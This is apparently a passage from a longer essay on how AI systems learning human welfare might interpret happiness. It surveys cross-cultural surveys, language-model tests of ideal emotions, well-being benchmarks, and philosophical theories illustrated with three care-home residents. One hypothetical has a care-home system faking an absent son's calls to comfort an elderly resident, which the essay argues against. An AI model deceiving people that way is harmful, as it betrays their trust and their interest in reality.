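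### A calm life or an exciting one

The best large survey of whether people prefer calm or excitement is the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which used nationally representative samples. Interviewers asked, "Would you rather live an exciting life or a calm life?" *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* (Joshanloo, 2022) reports that 121,207 people took part. *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, in the 2022 World Happiness Report, reports that 74.3% chose a calm life, 17.4% an exciting one and 8% both. *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* (Crabtree and Lai) gives slightly lower figures from the same survey, 72% for calm and 16% for exciting, and breaks the answers down by region.

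| Region | Calm | Both | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 85% | 3% | 10% |
| Latin America | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77% | 7% | 15% |
| United States and Canada | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| Eastern Europe | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Western Europe | 68% | 7% | 24% |
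| Southeast Asia | 68% | 9% | 21% |
| South Asia | 56% | 24% | 16% |

East Asia ranks first among the regions in preference for calm, both in this table and in Joshanloo's analysis, so the World Happiness Report chapter goes too far when it concludes that the preference has no particular association with Eastern countries. Some country figures do support that conclusion, since Cameroon, Tanzania and El Salvador are among the highest and Vietnam is the lowest, at 37.5%. If the strength of people's preference for calm follows a bell curve with the same spread in both regions, the difference between 85% in East Asia and 75% in the United States and Canada gives an effect size of about 0.36. This is close to the 0.32 for excitement in the pooled questionnaires, even though the two figures come from very different kinds of sample.

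The results for Latin America, where 82% of people chose a calm life, are harder to reconcile with the earlier studies. Ruby and colleagues found that Mexican students wanted excitement more than calm, and other researchers extended that pattern to Latin America in general. The extension looks wrong, or at least limited to students. Age may partly explain the difference, because Joshanloo found that people who chose a calm life were about five years older on average than the rest.

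The Affect Valuation Index has people rate each state separately, whereas Gallup asks them to choose between a calm life and an exciting one, although they can answer "both", as nearly a quarter of South Asians did. Their answers don't show how strongly they want either one. Someone who would rate calm at 5 and excitement at 4 chooses a calm life, and so does someone who would rate them at 5 and 1. A system that had only the poll results might remove nearly all excitement from the first person's life. It would need the ratings to learn how much of each state people want, and the poll to learn which they would keep if they couldn't have both.

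The question also asks about lives rather than feelings, and "a calm life" could mean either serenity or freedom from war, debt and trouble with the police. The survey's designers tested the questions on about ten people in each of seven countries, according to the appendix to the World Happiness Report chapter. That would have exposed a confusing question, but probably not a difference in what "calm" suggests in Lebanon and in Italy. The chapter suggests that people in poorer countries may want calm as a refuge, though Joshanloo found almost no relation between the preference and national wealth. He did find a slightly stronger preference for calm where people reported more negative emotion and more injustice. Gallup also ran the survey during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people who chose calm may have been asking for better circumstances, which is close to the fortune sense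 of happiness.

### Adding up good and bad feelings

Two people with the same feelings may add them up differently. In *What Constitutes a Good Life?* (Wirtz, Chiu and colleagues, 2009), 16 European American and 22 Asian American students carried pocket computers on their spring break trips. Seven times a day, the device prompted them to rate five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions from 0 to 6. Four weeks after the trip they recalled how they had felt, and a week later they said whether they would take the same trip again.

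For European Americans, wanting to repeat the trip was significantly related only to the good feelings they remembered. For Asian Americans it was related to both, and bad feelings were the better predictor. If *P* is remembered positive feeling and *N* is remembered negative feeling, the fitted scores, leaving out a constant for each group, were

European Americans: 0.58*P* − 0.09*N*

Asian Americans: 0.42*P* − 1.18*N*

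The two formulas rank a thrilling but stressful trip (*P* = 5, *N* = 2) and a milder one (*P* = 4, *N* = 1) differently. The European American formula gives the thrilling trip 2.72 and the milder one 2.23, while the Asian American formula gives them −0.26 and 0.50. The exact weights are very uncertain with so few students, but Wirtz and colleagues found a similar difference when people judged a friendship. A system that used one group's weights for everybody could therefore rank people's holidays wrongly even if it measured their feelings perfectly.

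The two groups differed more in how they remembered their trips than in how they felt during them. Average positive ratings during the trips were similar, at 3.85 for European Americans and 3.63 for Asian Americans, but afterwards European Americans remembered 4.91 and Asian Americans 4.22. Asian Americans' negative ratings rose from 0.90 during the trips to 1.93 in memory, while European Americans' rose only from 0.85 to 1.31. A survey taken a month later would have shown a large difference in happiness, although the difference during the trips was small. People from different cultures might also disagree about whether the system should give more weight to the holiday or to the memory of it.

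### Which countries look happiest

The choice of question can change a national ranking. In the World Happiness Report (2022), which ranks countries by how people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the top four were Finland, Denmark, Iceland and Switzerland. In 2020, the poll behind the ranking also asked whether people's lives were in balance, whether they felt at peace with their lives, and whether they had felt calm for much of the previous day.

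| Rank | Life evaluation | Life in balance | At peace with life | Calm yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finland | Finland and Malta (tied) | Netherlands | Vietnam |
| 2 | Denmark | | Iceland | Jamaica |
| 3 | Iceland | Switzerland | Taiwan | Philippines |
| 4 | Switzerland | Romania | Finland | Kyrgyzstan |

Finland ranks high on every question, including fifth for calm. The ranking of other countries depends more on what the interviewer asked. Rich European countries tend to come out on top when people judge their lives as a whole, but poorer countries do when people report how they felt yesterday. Across all 116 countries, Joshanloo found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the preference for a calm life and an index of how balanced, peaceful and calm people felt. This gives little support to the idea that people want whatever they lack, although Vietnam fits it, coming first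 for feeling calm and last for wanting a calm life.

A system that measured welfare by life evaluation, the most widely used measure of happiness, would have little reason to provide calm, though about three quarters of people say they want a calm life. In the World Happiness Report chapter's analysis of about 95,000 people, having felt calm the day before added only 0.02 points to a person's life evaluation, which is indistinguishable from zero. Feeling at peace with life added 0.46. The analysis also controlled for stress, worry and enjoyment, which may have absorbed some of the effect of calm.

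### Ideals for unfamiliar lives

Better samples and wording would fix some of these problems, but people would still answer with the lives they know in mind. Someone who puts the ideal at 7 out of 10 may have noticed that very satisfied people become complacent, or that their friends resent them. A powerful system might be able to provide the satisfaction without either. We can't tell from the survey answer whether that person would then want a 9, or would still prefer a 7 because a life with nothing left to wish for seems empty.

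High ideals are no easier to extend to unfamiliar kinds of life. A German who gives the ideal person a 9 is probably imagining someone with a good marriage and satisfying work, not someone whom a drug keeps satisfied whatever happens. Likewise, people who chose a calm life in 2020 were comparing it with the excitement available to them, some of which was dangerous or expensive, and weren't considering centuries of uninterrupted calm.

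Researchers could get closer to people's considered views by asking follow-up questions. They could ask the Japanese students how much happiness they would want if nobody envied them, or ask people who prefer calm whether they would still prefer it if excitement carried no risk. They could also describe the unfamiliar life in detail, let people argue about it, and ask again a month later. None of these surveys did that, so their results are people's first answers about lives much like their own.

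## Tests of language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the closest existing systems to a welfare-learning system. They learn the word "happiness" from enormous amounts of text. Developers then adjust them with preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers have tried to identify the resulting conception of happiness, mostly by giving models tests designed for people.

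### How a model would "like" to feel

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, ERNIE 4.5, to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings. They did this in English and in Chinese, 100 times for each combination of model and language.

The models rated both excitement and calm higher in English than in Chinese. If switching languages had also switched the culture a model reflected, its ratings of excitement should have been higher in English and its ratings of calm higher in Chinese. The table compares the models' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the uncorrected human averages from the 2025 meta-analysis.

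| Who answered | Ideal excitement | Ideal calm | Lead of calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the meta-analysis | 3.54 | 3.95 | 0.41 |
| Models, English prompts | 4.52 | 4.93 | 0.41 |
| Models, Chinese prompts | 4.12 | 4.72 | 0.60 |

Hu and colleagues say the result for calm contradicts the human pattern, but they took that pattern from the 2006 studies. In the meta-analysis, European Americans valued both excitement and calm more than East Asians did, which matches the models' higher ratings of both in English. The models also rated calm above excitement by a wider margin in Chinese than in English, which fits the meta-analysis too. But that match may be an artifact of the scale, because the English ratings of calm were so close to 5 that they had almost no room to rise.

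The differences between languages (*d* = 0.93 for excitement and 0.92 for calm) aren't comparable with those in the human studies (0.32 and 0.15). *d* measures a difference relative to the spread in the data, which is between people in the human studies but between repeated runs of two models here.

The models' ratings were also much higher than people's. ERNIE rated calm feelings at the maximum of 5 in all 100 of its English runs. Hu and colleagues think that preference training has given the models a relentlessly positive "helpful assistant" manner, which hides whatever cultural leanings they have. This is plausible, but the study did not compare any model before and after preference training. Hu and colleagues also say that people, unlike the models, trade excitement off against calm, but the pooled human ratings show no such trade-off.

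Whatever the cause of ERNIE's ratings, a system that used them as a target would aim for calm all the time, which is more than the average person wants.

The models' countries of origin predicted little about how much they favored excitement. Baidu's ERNIE rated ideal excitement higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o did (4.65 against 4.00), the reverse of the supposed national pattern. When Hu and colleagues asked for a description of an ideal state, ERNIE used 1.88 excited words per answer and GPT-4o used 0.06. Pictures of someone achieving an important goal did follow the supposed pattern. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew 113 excited scenes and 2 calm ones, while Baidu's iRAG-1.0 drew 79 and 41. But with only one company from each country, nobody can tell whether these differences come from the country or the company.

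The models leaned towards calm in words, as most people did in the Gallup poll, and towards excitement in pictures. The pictures may reflect ideas about success more than ideas about happiness, since few people imagine feeling calm when they achieve a great goal.

### How a model expects other people to feel

A model could give odd answers about its own imagined ideals and still understand other people's feelings. Early models understood those feelings poorly outside English. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) studied models that represent each phrase as a list of numbers, and used those numbers to measure the distances among 271 emotions in different languages. In models trained on a single language, the Japanese distances barely resembled the English ones (a correlation of 0.06). In a model trained on many languages, the correlation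 was 0.49. Some of the mismatch between the single-language models could come from differences in their training data, but shared training does seem to have pulled Japanese emotion words towards the English pattern.

Havaldar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 19 questions about emotional situations. Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated how well the answers suited the culture. Questions in Japanese or Chinese produced less suitable answers than English questions that began with "You live in Japan" or "You live in China". When asked in English about confronting a friend in the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would feel nervous, but when asked in Japanese, it answered that this would be fun and exciting. The translation may partly explain the difference, because the Japanese word for "confront" also suggests a contest, and GPT-4 may have answered as if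 the friends were playing a game.

In January 2026, Dai, Shen and colleagues published a much larger test, *Tears or Cheers?*, with 1,566 scenarios in each of seven languages, some with pictures. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning in East Asia but might look festive elsewhere. At least five native speakers per language chose the most fitting of 14 emotions for each scenario, and the majority answer counted as correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 17 models tested on the text scenarios. It averaged 47% correct across the languages, with 58% in English and 36% in Japanese. Random guessing would give about 7%.

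To find hard cases, Dai and colleagues kept only scenarios for which three models had predicted different emotions in different languages, and then favoured those with the widest disagreement. These scores therefore don't show how often models misread ordinary situations.

To measure any lean towards excitement, they sorted the 14 emotions by valence and arousal. For each of the four resulting groups, they calculated

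bias = 100 × (number of predictions in the group − number of correct answers in the group) / total number of correct answers

On the text scenarios, GPT-4o overpredicted pleasant high-arousal emotions by 14.2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overpredicted unpleasant high-arousal ones by 10.6. The models mostly underpredicted low-arousal emotions. The most striking shortfall, about 20 points in Japanese, was in embarrassment and sadness. This is evidence that models underpredict quiet unhappiness in Japanese, but not that they underpredict serenity.

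The way Dai and colleagues sorted emotions reflects a particular conception of happiness. They put "happiness" with amusement and surprise in the high-arousal group and contentment in the low-arousal group, whereas Tsai's Affect Valuation Index puts "happy" and "content" together at middling arousal. If native speakers chose contentment and a model chose happiness, the benchmark would record a lean towards excitement, but the Index would not. This can't explain the whole result, since models also overused surprise and amusement, but it makes the 14.2 points hard to interpret.

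Giving instructions in the same language as the scenario didn't reliably help. On Japanese scenarios with pictures, the model Gemma 3 27B scored 30% with Japanese instructions, 39% with Arabic ones and 44% with English ones. The instruction language evidently affects how well the model performs the task, so changing it is a poor way to change the model's cultural perspective.

### Tone is not an ideal

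A model can write excitedly or calmly regardless of what it says about ideal emotions. To measure this, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (*REGARD*, July 2026) asked 19 models in Russian what they thought of 500 people, places, events and other subjects from 12 post-Soviet countries. Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for valence, arousal and how powerful the subject appeared.

Average arousal ranged from 0.34 for the Russian model YandexGPT to 0.58 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7, while valence varied less. YandexGPT wrote that the earthquake that devastated Armenia in 1988 was a reminder of the importance of earthquake safety, while Gemma 4 wrote about suffering that left an unhealed wound in people's memory.

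Country of origin did not explain the differences, and two other Russian models were among the more expressive. The models with the calmest writing were mostly those that gave the most stock answers (a correlation of −0.81 between arousal and the share of such answers). Excluding the stock answers still left a gap of 0.14 between the most expressive and most evasive groups, so evasion doesn't fully explain the differences. The arousal scores are also uncertain, because the two scoring models' ratings correlated at only 0.46, though they ranked the 19 models in nearly the same order.

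Chetvergov and colleagues measured how models write about public subjects, so their result is not direct evidence about happiness. But it is a reason not to infer from calm writing that a model has learned a calm ideal, since the calm may come from a developer's wish to avoid controversy. Models also differ in how they express good moods. In *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025), Llama 3 wrote less excitedly when told to play a character in a more pleasant mood, while Mistral wrote more excitedly.

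### Predicting how satisfied people are

Governments and charities might use language models to estimate well-being where surveys are scarce. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tried this with 64,000 people from 64 countries in the World Values Survey. They gave four models each person's country, income, health, education and other details, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

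The models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the same survey, and they did not fit the models to any of it. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their size, because it shows that the models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and that most gave too much to education.

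The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, countries' actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute to training text that comes mainly from rich countries.

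A model's errors in predicting survey answers may overstate its errors about welfare. If Mexico's lead comes partly from a readiness to give high numbers, a prediction without that lead could be closer to how Mexicans feel. But the models could not have detected this, and a charity that relied on them would underestimate the need in Ethiopia.

Correcting the models is possible but imprecise. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied than people elsewhere. Its predictions improved for four African countries but also changed for Latin America, which the added sentence didn't mention.

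Another of their experiments is relevant to how a model extends a concept. They wrote fake research papers reporting, for example, that listening to unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied. They then asked the models how satisfied people would be in cases that fell between these, such as having a pet dragon. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction shifted smoothly with how similar the wording was to one example or the other, while Claude's predictions barely changed.

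The researchers take this as evidence that models rely on resemblance between words instead of understanding. This conclusion is a little harsh, because a person who knew nothing else about unicorns and dinosaurs might also guess that a dragon falls in between. Relying on resemblance would still be dangerous for a welfare-learning system. "Satisfied because her business succeeded" and "satisfied because she believes her business succeeded" are close in wording, but the difference matters greatly if good fortune is part of happiness.

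### Whose flourishing the benchmarks reward

Several groups now score models on whether their answers help people flourish. Anyone who writes such a benchmark has to define flourishing, and developers who train for a high score adopt that definition.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organizations. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that six of the benchmark's seven dimensions come from a Harvard research programme: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial stability. The benchmark defines happiness as being satisfied with life and usually feeling happy, and it doesn't distinguish excitement from calm. It covers some aspects of good fortune separately, under health and financial stability.

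The seventh dimension is faith. The Harvard programme's director, Tyler VanderWeele, regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not a principal component of it. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a component after the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more. They treated a possible cause of flourishing as part of it. The distinction between cause and part was also hard to draw for luck and happiness.

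The arithmetic makes this decision matter. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores:

overall = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₇)^(1/7)

A model with 100 on six dimensions and 0 on faith would score 0 overall. The formula is meant to stop a model from making up for harm in one area with excellence in another, but it also implies that no amount of happiness can make up for a lack of faith.

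More than a fifth of the benchmark's questions ask whether an action is wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". For open questions, a judge model can award one point for cultural sensitivity and up to twelve for following the principles of the relevant dimension. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may be skewed towards Western ideas of well-being.

A model's score depends heavily on how the test defines flourishing. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same 807 questions under the original criteria and under Christian ones, with model judges playing Christian experts for the latter. The average score was 78 under the original criteria and 61 under the Christian ones. Health scores fell by only 5 points, but happiness scores fell by 21,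 because the models' answers dealt with managing emotions and personal fulfilment and contained little about gratitude, hope or joy amid suffering.

Stricter marking could explain a general fall in scores, but not the change in ranking. Grok 4 tied for first place under the general criteria with 85, and the Chinese model Qwen3 235B scored 83. Under the Christian criteria, Qwen3 came first with 70 and Grok 4 dropped to 63, so a developer comparing the two models on these scores would choose a different one depending on the criteria used.

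In one example, a user hurt by a close friend asks how to forgive. An answer that recommends journaling and therapy scores low on the Christian version, and one that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer scores high. The second may well be better for a Christian, but the question doesn't reveal the user's religion.

Newer proposals focus on how a model's answers affect people rather than on the answers themselves. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) uses long conversations with simulated users. It takes its criteria from psychological theories of well-being and from experts, and leaves them open to revision because cultures conceive of flourishing differently. *Positive Alignment* (2026) would track changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, the three needs in a theory by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci.

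*Position* (2026) suggests following up with real users days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. This would be much better than judging text. But a model that learned to keep raising those scores would overshoot the level that most people called ideal in the 49-country survey.

### Who supplies the preferences

Preference training could also introduce the conception of happiness held by the people who compare the answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but who these workers are remains an open question because companies keep their practices private.

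*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, lists where its raters live. In the part covering general questions, 10.8% were in Canada, 3.3% in Australia and 2.8% each in India and Mexico. None were in China or Japan, and fewer than 0.05% were in South Korea. Raters in East Asia appear mainly in the multilingual part, where 12.9% were in China, 7.1% in South Korea and 4.4% in Japan. If an assistant learned from the general part how cheerful its answers should be, raters in East Asia had almost no influence on the result.

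Recruiting by language is only a partial remedy. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but most were international students, and the others were Japanese workers who had lived abroad. People who choose to live abroad may have unusual ideals.

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 papers whose benchmarks relied on human annotators and found that 17 reported nothing about who the annotators were. The few that named the annotators' country or region named only the United States, Canada or North America.

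Even if we knew where raters live, we wouldn't know what they taught a model about happiness. Raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, and nobody asks them whether serenity is better than elation. Their ideals could still affect the model indirectly if they prefer enthusiastic replies, but none of these datasets measured those ideals. Training then combines the raters' conflicting judgments into a single pattern of behaviour.

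### What a better test would vary

None of these studies observed a model making plans for a person, so none can show what goal a welfare-learning system built on one would pursue. A model can rate calm at 5 and still plan an exhausting weekend, because the travel guides in its training text describe many exhausting weekends. Questionnaires record a model's answers, and prediction tests measure how well it predicts people's feelings, but a system could correctly predict that a user wants calm and still pursue another goal.

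A more informative test would give a model some power over a person's life, in a simulation, and vary one thing at a time.

| What to vary | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Language of the request | Whether wording alone changes the plan |
| Country where the user lives | Whether the model applies a national stereotype |
| The user's own ideals | Whether the person outweighs the stereotype |
| Good fortune, with feelings held equal | Whether the model values circumstances for their own sake |
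| How much the model controls | Whether its plans drift towards an extreme |

Tests have to vary language and country separately because neither determines the other. Spanish speakers live in both Spain and Mexico, and Havaldar and colleagues admit that they treated language as if it were culture. A person's country doesn't determine their ideals either. If Mei writes in Chinese from Taipei that she loves loud concerts and finds quiet weekends dull, an assistant that books her a tea garden has relied on her language or location instead of what she said.

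A test of the fortune sense should not involve lying, because a model might refuse to deceive a user for reasons unrelated to happiness. The test could instead give the assistant only enough time either to correct an error in Mei's pension that she would never notice or to cheer her up for an afternoon. If it always chose to cheer her up, it would be acting on the feeling sense alone.

Researchers should also repeat the test with several wordings, several models from each country, and the same model before and after preference training. The last comparison would check Hu and colleagues' explanation for ERNIE's perfect scores.

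The amount of control matters most, because the candidate extensions agree on ordinary cases. A system that maximizes excitement and one that maximizes calm might both suggest dinner with friends for one free evening, but they would produce very different lives if they had a year and an unlimited budget.

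## Arguments about which conception a system should extend

A simulation could show which goal a system pursues when it has a year and an unlimited budget. Deciding whether that goal is the right one requires argument, because measuring what people mean by "happiness", or how they want to feel, does not establish what is good for them.

### Meaning, wanting and benefit

The philosopher Daniel Haybron, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), separates two uses of the word. In the psychological sense, happiness is a state of mind, like depression. In the well-being sense, a happy life is one that goes well for the person living it. Someone using the psychological sense can call happiness worthless without contradiction. Haybron imagines a high-achieving intellectual who thinks that only ignorant people are happy, and pities them. Calling a life happy in the well-being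 sense is a value judgment, so two people can agree on the meaning and still disagree about whether Genghis Khan had a happy life. One thinks he did because he got what he wanted, and the other thinks a life of evildoing is a poor one however successful it is.

Even if every Norwegian used *lykke* for a life that goes well, linguists would know what the word meant but not what makes lives go well. People's wishes don't establish this either, since a gambler may want the thrill of the casino more than anything and be worse off for getting it. People can even be satisfied without thinking they are well off. Haybron describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis, because he is now more grateful for it, yet believes he was better off before.

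How good a person's life seems often affects whether ordinary speakers call that person happy. Valerie Tiberius and Qiannan Li, in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2023), describe a study in which Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe gave people descriptions of characters with identical pleasant states of mind. People rated the characters with meaningful projects and relationships as much happier than those who led bad lives. Haybron, by contrast, thinks that if we learn that happy Ned's wife and friends secretly hate him, we still call him happy but stop thinking he is doing well. A system that learned "happy" from ratings like those in the study would learn a mixture of psychology and moral judgment.

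Haybron calls the everyday notion of happiness a "mongrel concept", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Ned Block, and suggests choosing a definition partly by what we need it for. A welfare-learning system has to learn what benefits people, and for that purpose what people mean by "happiness" and how they wish to feel are evidence, though sometimes poor evidence.

### Three residents

Suppose a company runs care homes in Osaka, Seoul and Chicago and lets one system set their emotional tone. The system picks the music, lighting and activities, and decides how the voice assistants greet people.

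Mrs Mori, 84, lives in the Osaka home. She used to run a karaoke bar and likes noise and company. Mr Kang, 79, hiked every weekend until he moved into the Seoul home, which has too few staff for outings. He now says he wants only peace and quiet. In Chicago, Dorothy, 88, is waiting for a call from her son, who no longer phones.

### Pleasantness, whatever the arousal

The system could aim for the best balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, giving equal weight to excited and calm pleasure. It would then have no reason to rank one culture's favourite feelings above another's. It could also serve residents with dementia, who may be unable to state an ideal but can still enjoy a song or be frightened by a dark corridor. Welfare hedonists believe that pleasant experience is what ultimately benefits people. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out that,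 on this view, pleasure benefits people whether or not they value it. If it benefited them only because they desired it, hedonism would be a theory about desire.

It is hard to stay neutral between excitement and calm. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century utilitarian, measured pleasures partly by their intensity. On social media, arousal rises as posts become more pleasant, so a system that looked for outward signs of intense pleasure would probably find more of them at Mrs Mori's karaoke than in a quiet garden. The Epicureans were also hedonists, but they favored calm. As Tiberius and Li explain, the Epicureans thought the pleasure of satisfying a recurring desire was too unstable to be happiness. The pleasure of eating, for example, fades once a person is full. They identified happiness with *ataraxia*, a lasting freedom from disturbance.

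John Stuart Mill hoped to rank two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. But people who have experienced both excitement and calm disagree about which is better. Tiberius and Li raise the deeper objection that Socrates's preference for philosophy doesn't show that philosophy is better for someone with other tastes.

Dorothy's case is harder for a hedonist. The system could imitate her son's voice and ring her every Sunday. If she never found out, she would feel the same as if he had really called, and a hedonist would have to count her as equally well off. Robert Nozick made the general objection with his "experience machine", which would give its users a more pleasant life than they could have outside it. He thought many people would refuse to plug in because they care about being in touch with reality. Felipe De Brigard surveyed people's reactions to the machine and argued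 that they refuse because they favour the status quo. That weakens the refusal as evidence against hedonism, but it doesn't explain Dorothy's preference, because she wants her situation to change and wants her son to be the one who changes it.

Haybron's own theory identifies happiness with a person's whole emotional condition, not just the pleasure of the moment. One version of the theory includes joy, a sense of vitality, and tranquillity, so excitement and calm can both be part of happiness. He gives the example of a deeply distressed person who keeps busy enough to have a mostly pleasant time, apart from tearful breakdowns in occasional quiet moments. A home that ran bingo, films and singalongs all day could put Dorothy in that position, and her average mood score would look excellent. In *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, Haybron (2008) argues that happiness matters because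 it is part of fulfilling one's nature. He also requires happiness to be authentic, which seems to rule out the imitation son.

### Each person's own ideal

Alternatively, the system could ask people how they want to feel and help them feel that way. Mrs Mori would get her karaoke, even though the average Japanese participant in the questionnaire studies valued excitement less than the Americans or South Koreans did. This fits the liberal view that how well a person's life is going is largely for that person to decide. It also has some empirical support, since Tamir and her colleagues found that people who felt the emotions they wanted to feel were happier.

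Mr Kang's stated ideal is harder to trust. The philosopher Hugh Breakey defines adaptive preferences as those that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling their desires back to what is probable or possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes one kind, "sour grapes", in which people reject an aspiration because they can't fulfil it. In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the test of a just choice when the process that shaped the wants may already have settled the choice. If Mr Kang wants quiet because a staff shortage ended the outings, a system that gives him quiet has mistaken his adjustment to the shortage for his ideal.

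Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such preferences. Elster thinks they are not autonomous. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object that they lead people away from what is objectively good. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more central to quality of life than others. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, worries that calling these preferences a failure of autonomy encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people say. She would define them by a conception of well-being that allows for cultural differences. Her worry applies here, because developers who valued excitement could easily dismiss every wish for calm among people in Seoul as resignation.

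People also adapt towards excitement. A retired salesman in Chicago may want to feel enthusiastic because forty years of selling required it. The residents of all three homes spend their days following someone else's plan, and if the card-game experiments are a guide, people who do this come to want more calm. Ruling out every ideal that circumstances have shaped would leave hardly any.

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) proposes a better test, which is how the person appraises the adapted preference. The system could find a van and a volunteer, get Mr Kang to the hills once, and ask whether he is glad to have stopped missing them. If he says he is, then quiet is his ideal, even though he came to it by adapting. His appraisal could have adapted too, but a day out costs little and should reveal more than another questionnaire.

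The system's offers would influence what Mr Kang wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this point about AI in general and adds that it is unclear which level should have authority when people have preferences at several levels. For example, Mr Kang might want quiet, wish he still wanted the hills, and resent being asked.

### The ideal of the person's culture

Mrs Mori shares a lounge with forty other people, and only one kind of music can play there at a time, so the local culture's ideal is a natural default. Krys, Haas and colleagues make a broader case for cultural standards in *Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being* (2022). They question whether researchers can conclude that well-being is higher in country A than in country B if they measure it as people in country A understand it. Their measure combines life satisfaction with interdependent happiness.

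If the system relied on the pooled questionnaires, it would make the Osaka home quieter than the other two. But most participants in those studies were students, and older people wanted less excitement. On that trend, an 80-year-old would rate ideal excitement about 0.36 points lower than a 20-year-old would, which is also the gap between South Korea and Japan. If the trend holds into old age, Mr Kang's generation in Seoul wants about as much excitement as students in Osaka do.

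A culture's ideal might also mean what its admired thinkers taught, which can differ from what most of its members want. Tiberius and Li explain that Confucians and Taoists both distinguished true happiness from the ordinary pursuit of wealth, honour and comfort. The calm that Confucians praised is the satisfaction of approving of one's own conduct, which dim lighting and slow music couldn't produce. A system that took the Confucian ideal seriously would have to give residents something worth doing for one another.

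Cultural norms can also work against the people who live under them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that oppressive norms shape preferences in ways that seem contrary to a person's interests. A defender of the cultural ideal can reply that it is only a starting point, which any resident may override. That is a sensible policy, but a defender who adopts it can no longer claim that culture determines what is good for someone. The system should then treat Mrs Mori's culture as a first guess about her, and drop that guess once she asks for the microphone.

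### Favourable circumstances

Anyone who uses "happy" in the fortune sense would see at once that Dorothy's problem is her son's absence, not her mood. A system that promoted good circumstances would try to find out why he had stopped ringing. In Seoul it would press the company to hire more staff. Philosophers who hold objective list theories believe that some things benefit people whatever they feel or want, so they can explain why the imitation calls would be bad for Dorothy even if she never learned they were fake.

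One objection is that some people are happy without good circumstances. Confucius praised his student Yan Hui for keeping his joy while living in a narrow lane on a bowl of food and a ladle of water. The Stoics argued that a person can use wealth well or badly, so only virtue is reliably good. Aristotle, unlike the Stoics, thought happiness requires some resources, but he too thought a happy life is one the person enjoys living.

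The obvious reply is to add enjoyment and good character to the list of things that benefit people. Someone then has to decide what else belongs on it, and residents may reject the result. For example, a committee might list group singing among the goods of old age, and Mr Kang might disagree.

Part of Dorothy's case doesn't depend on the list. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (June 2026) argues that AI should have a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to people's differing values only above it. A system held to that floor would have to be honest with Dorothy, so it couldn't fake the calls, whichever theory of welfare is correct.

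### What people would want after reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his words but disappoint him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. He proposed that a powerful AI begin by working out the volition of humankind, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge.

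This has an advantage over asking people, because it corrects mistakes. For example, Mr Kang may not know that there is now a step-free trail near the home. Yudkowsky also describes three ways an extrapolated wish can be unreliable.

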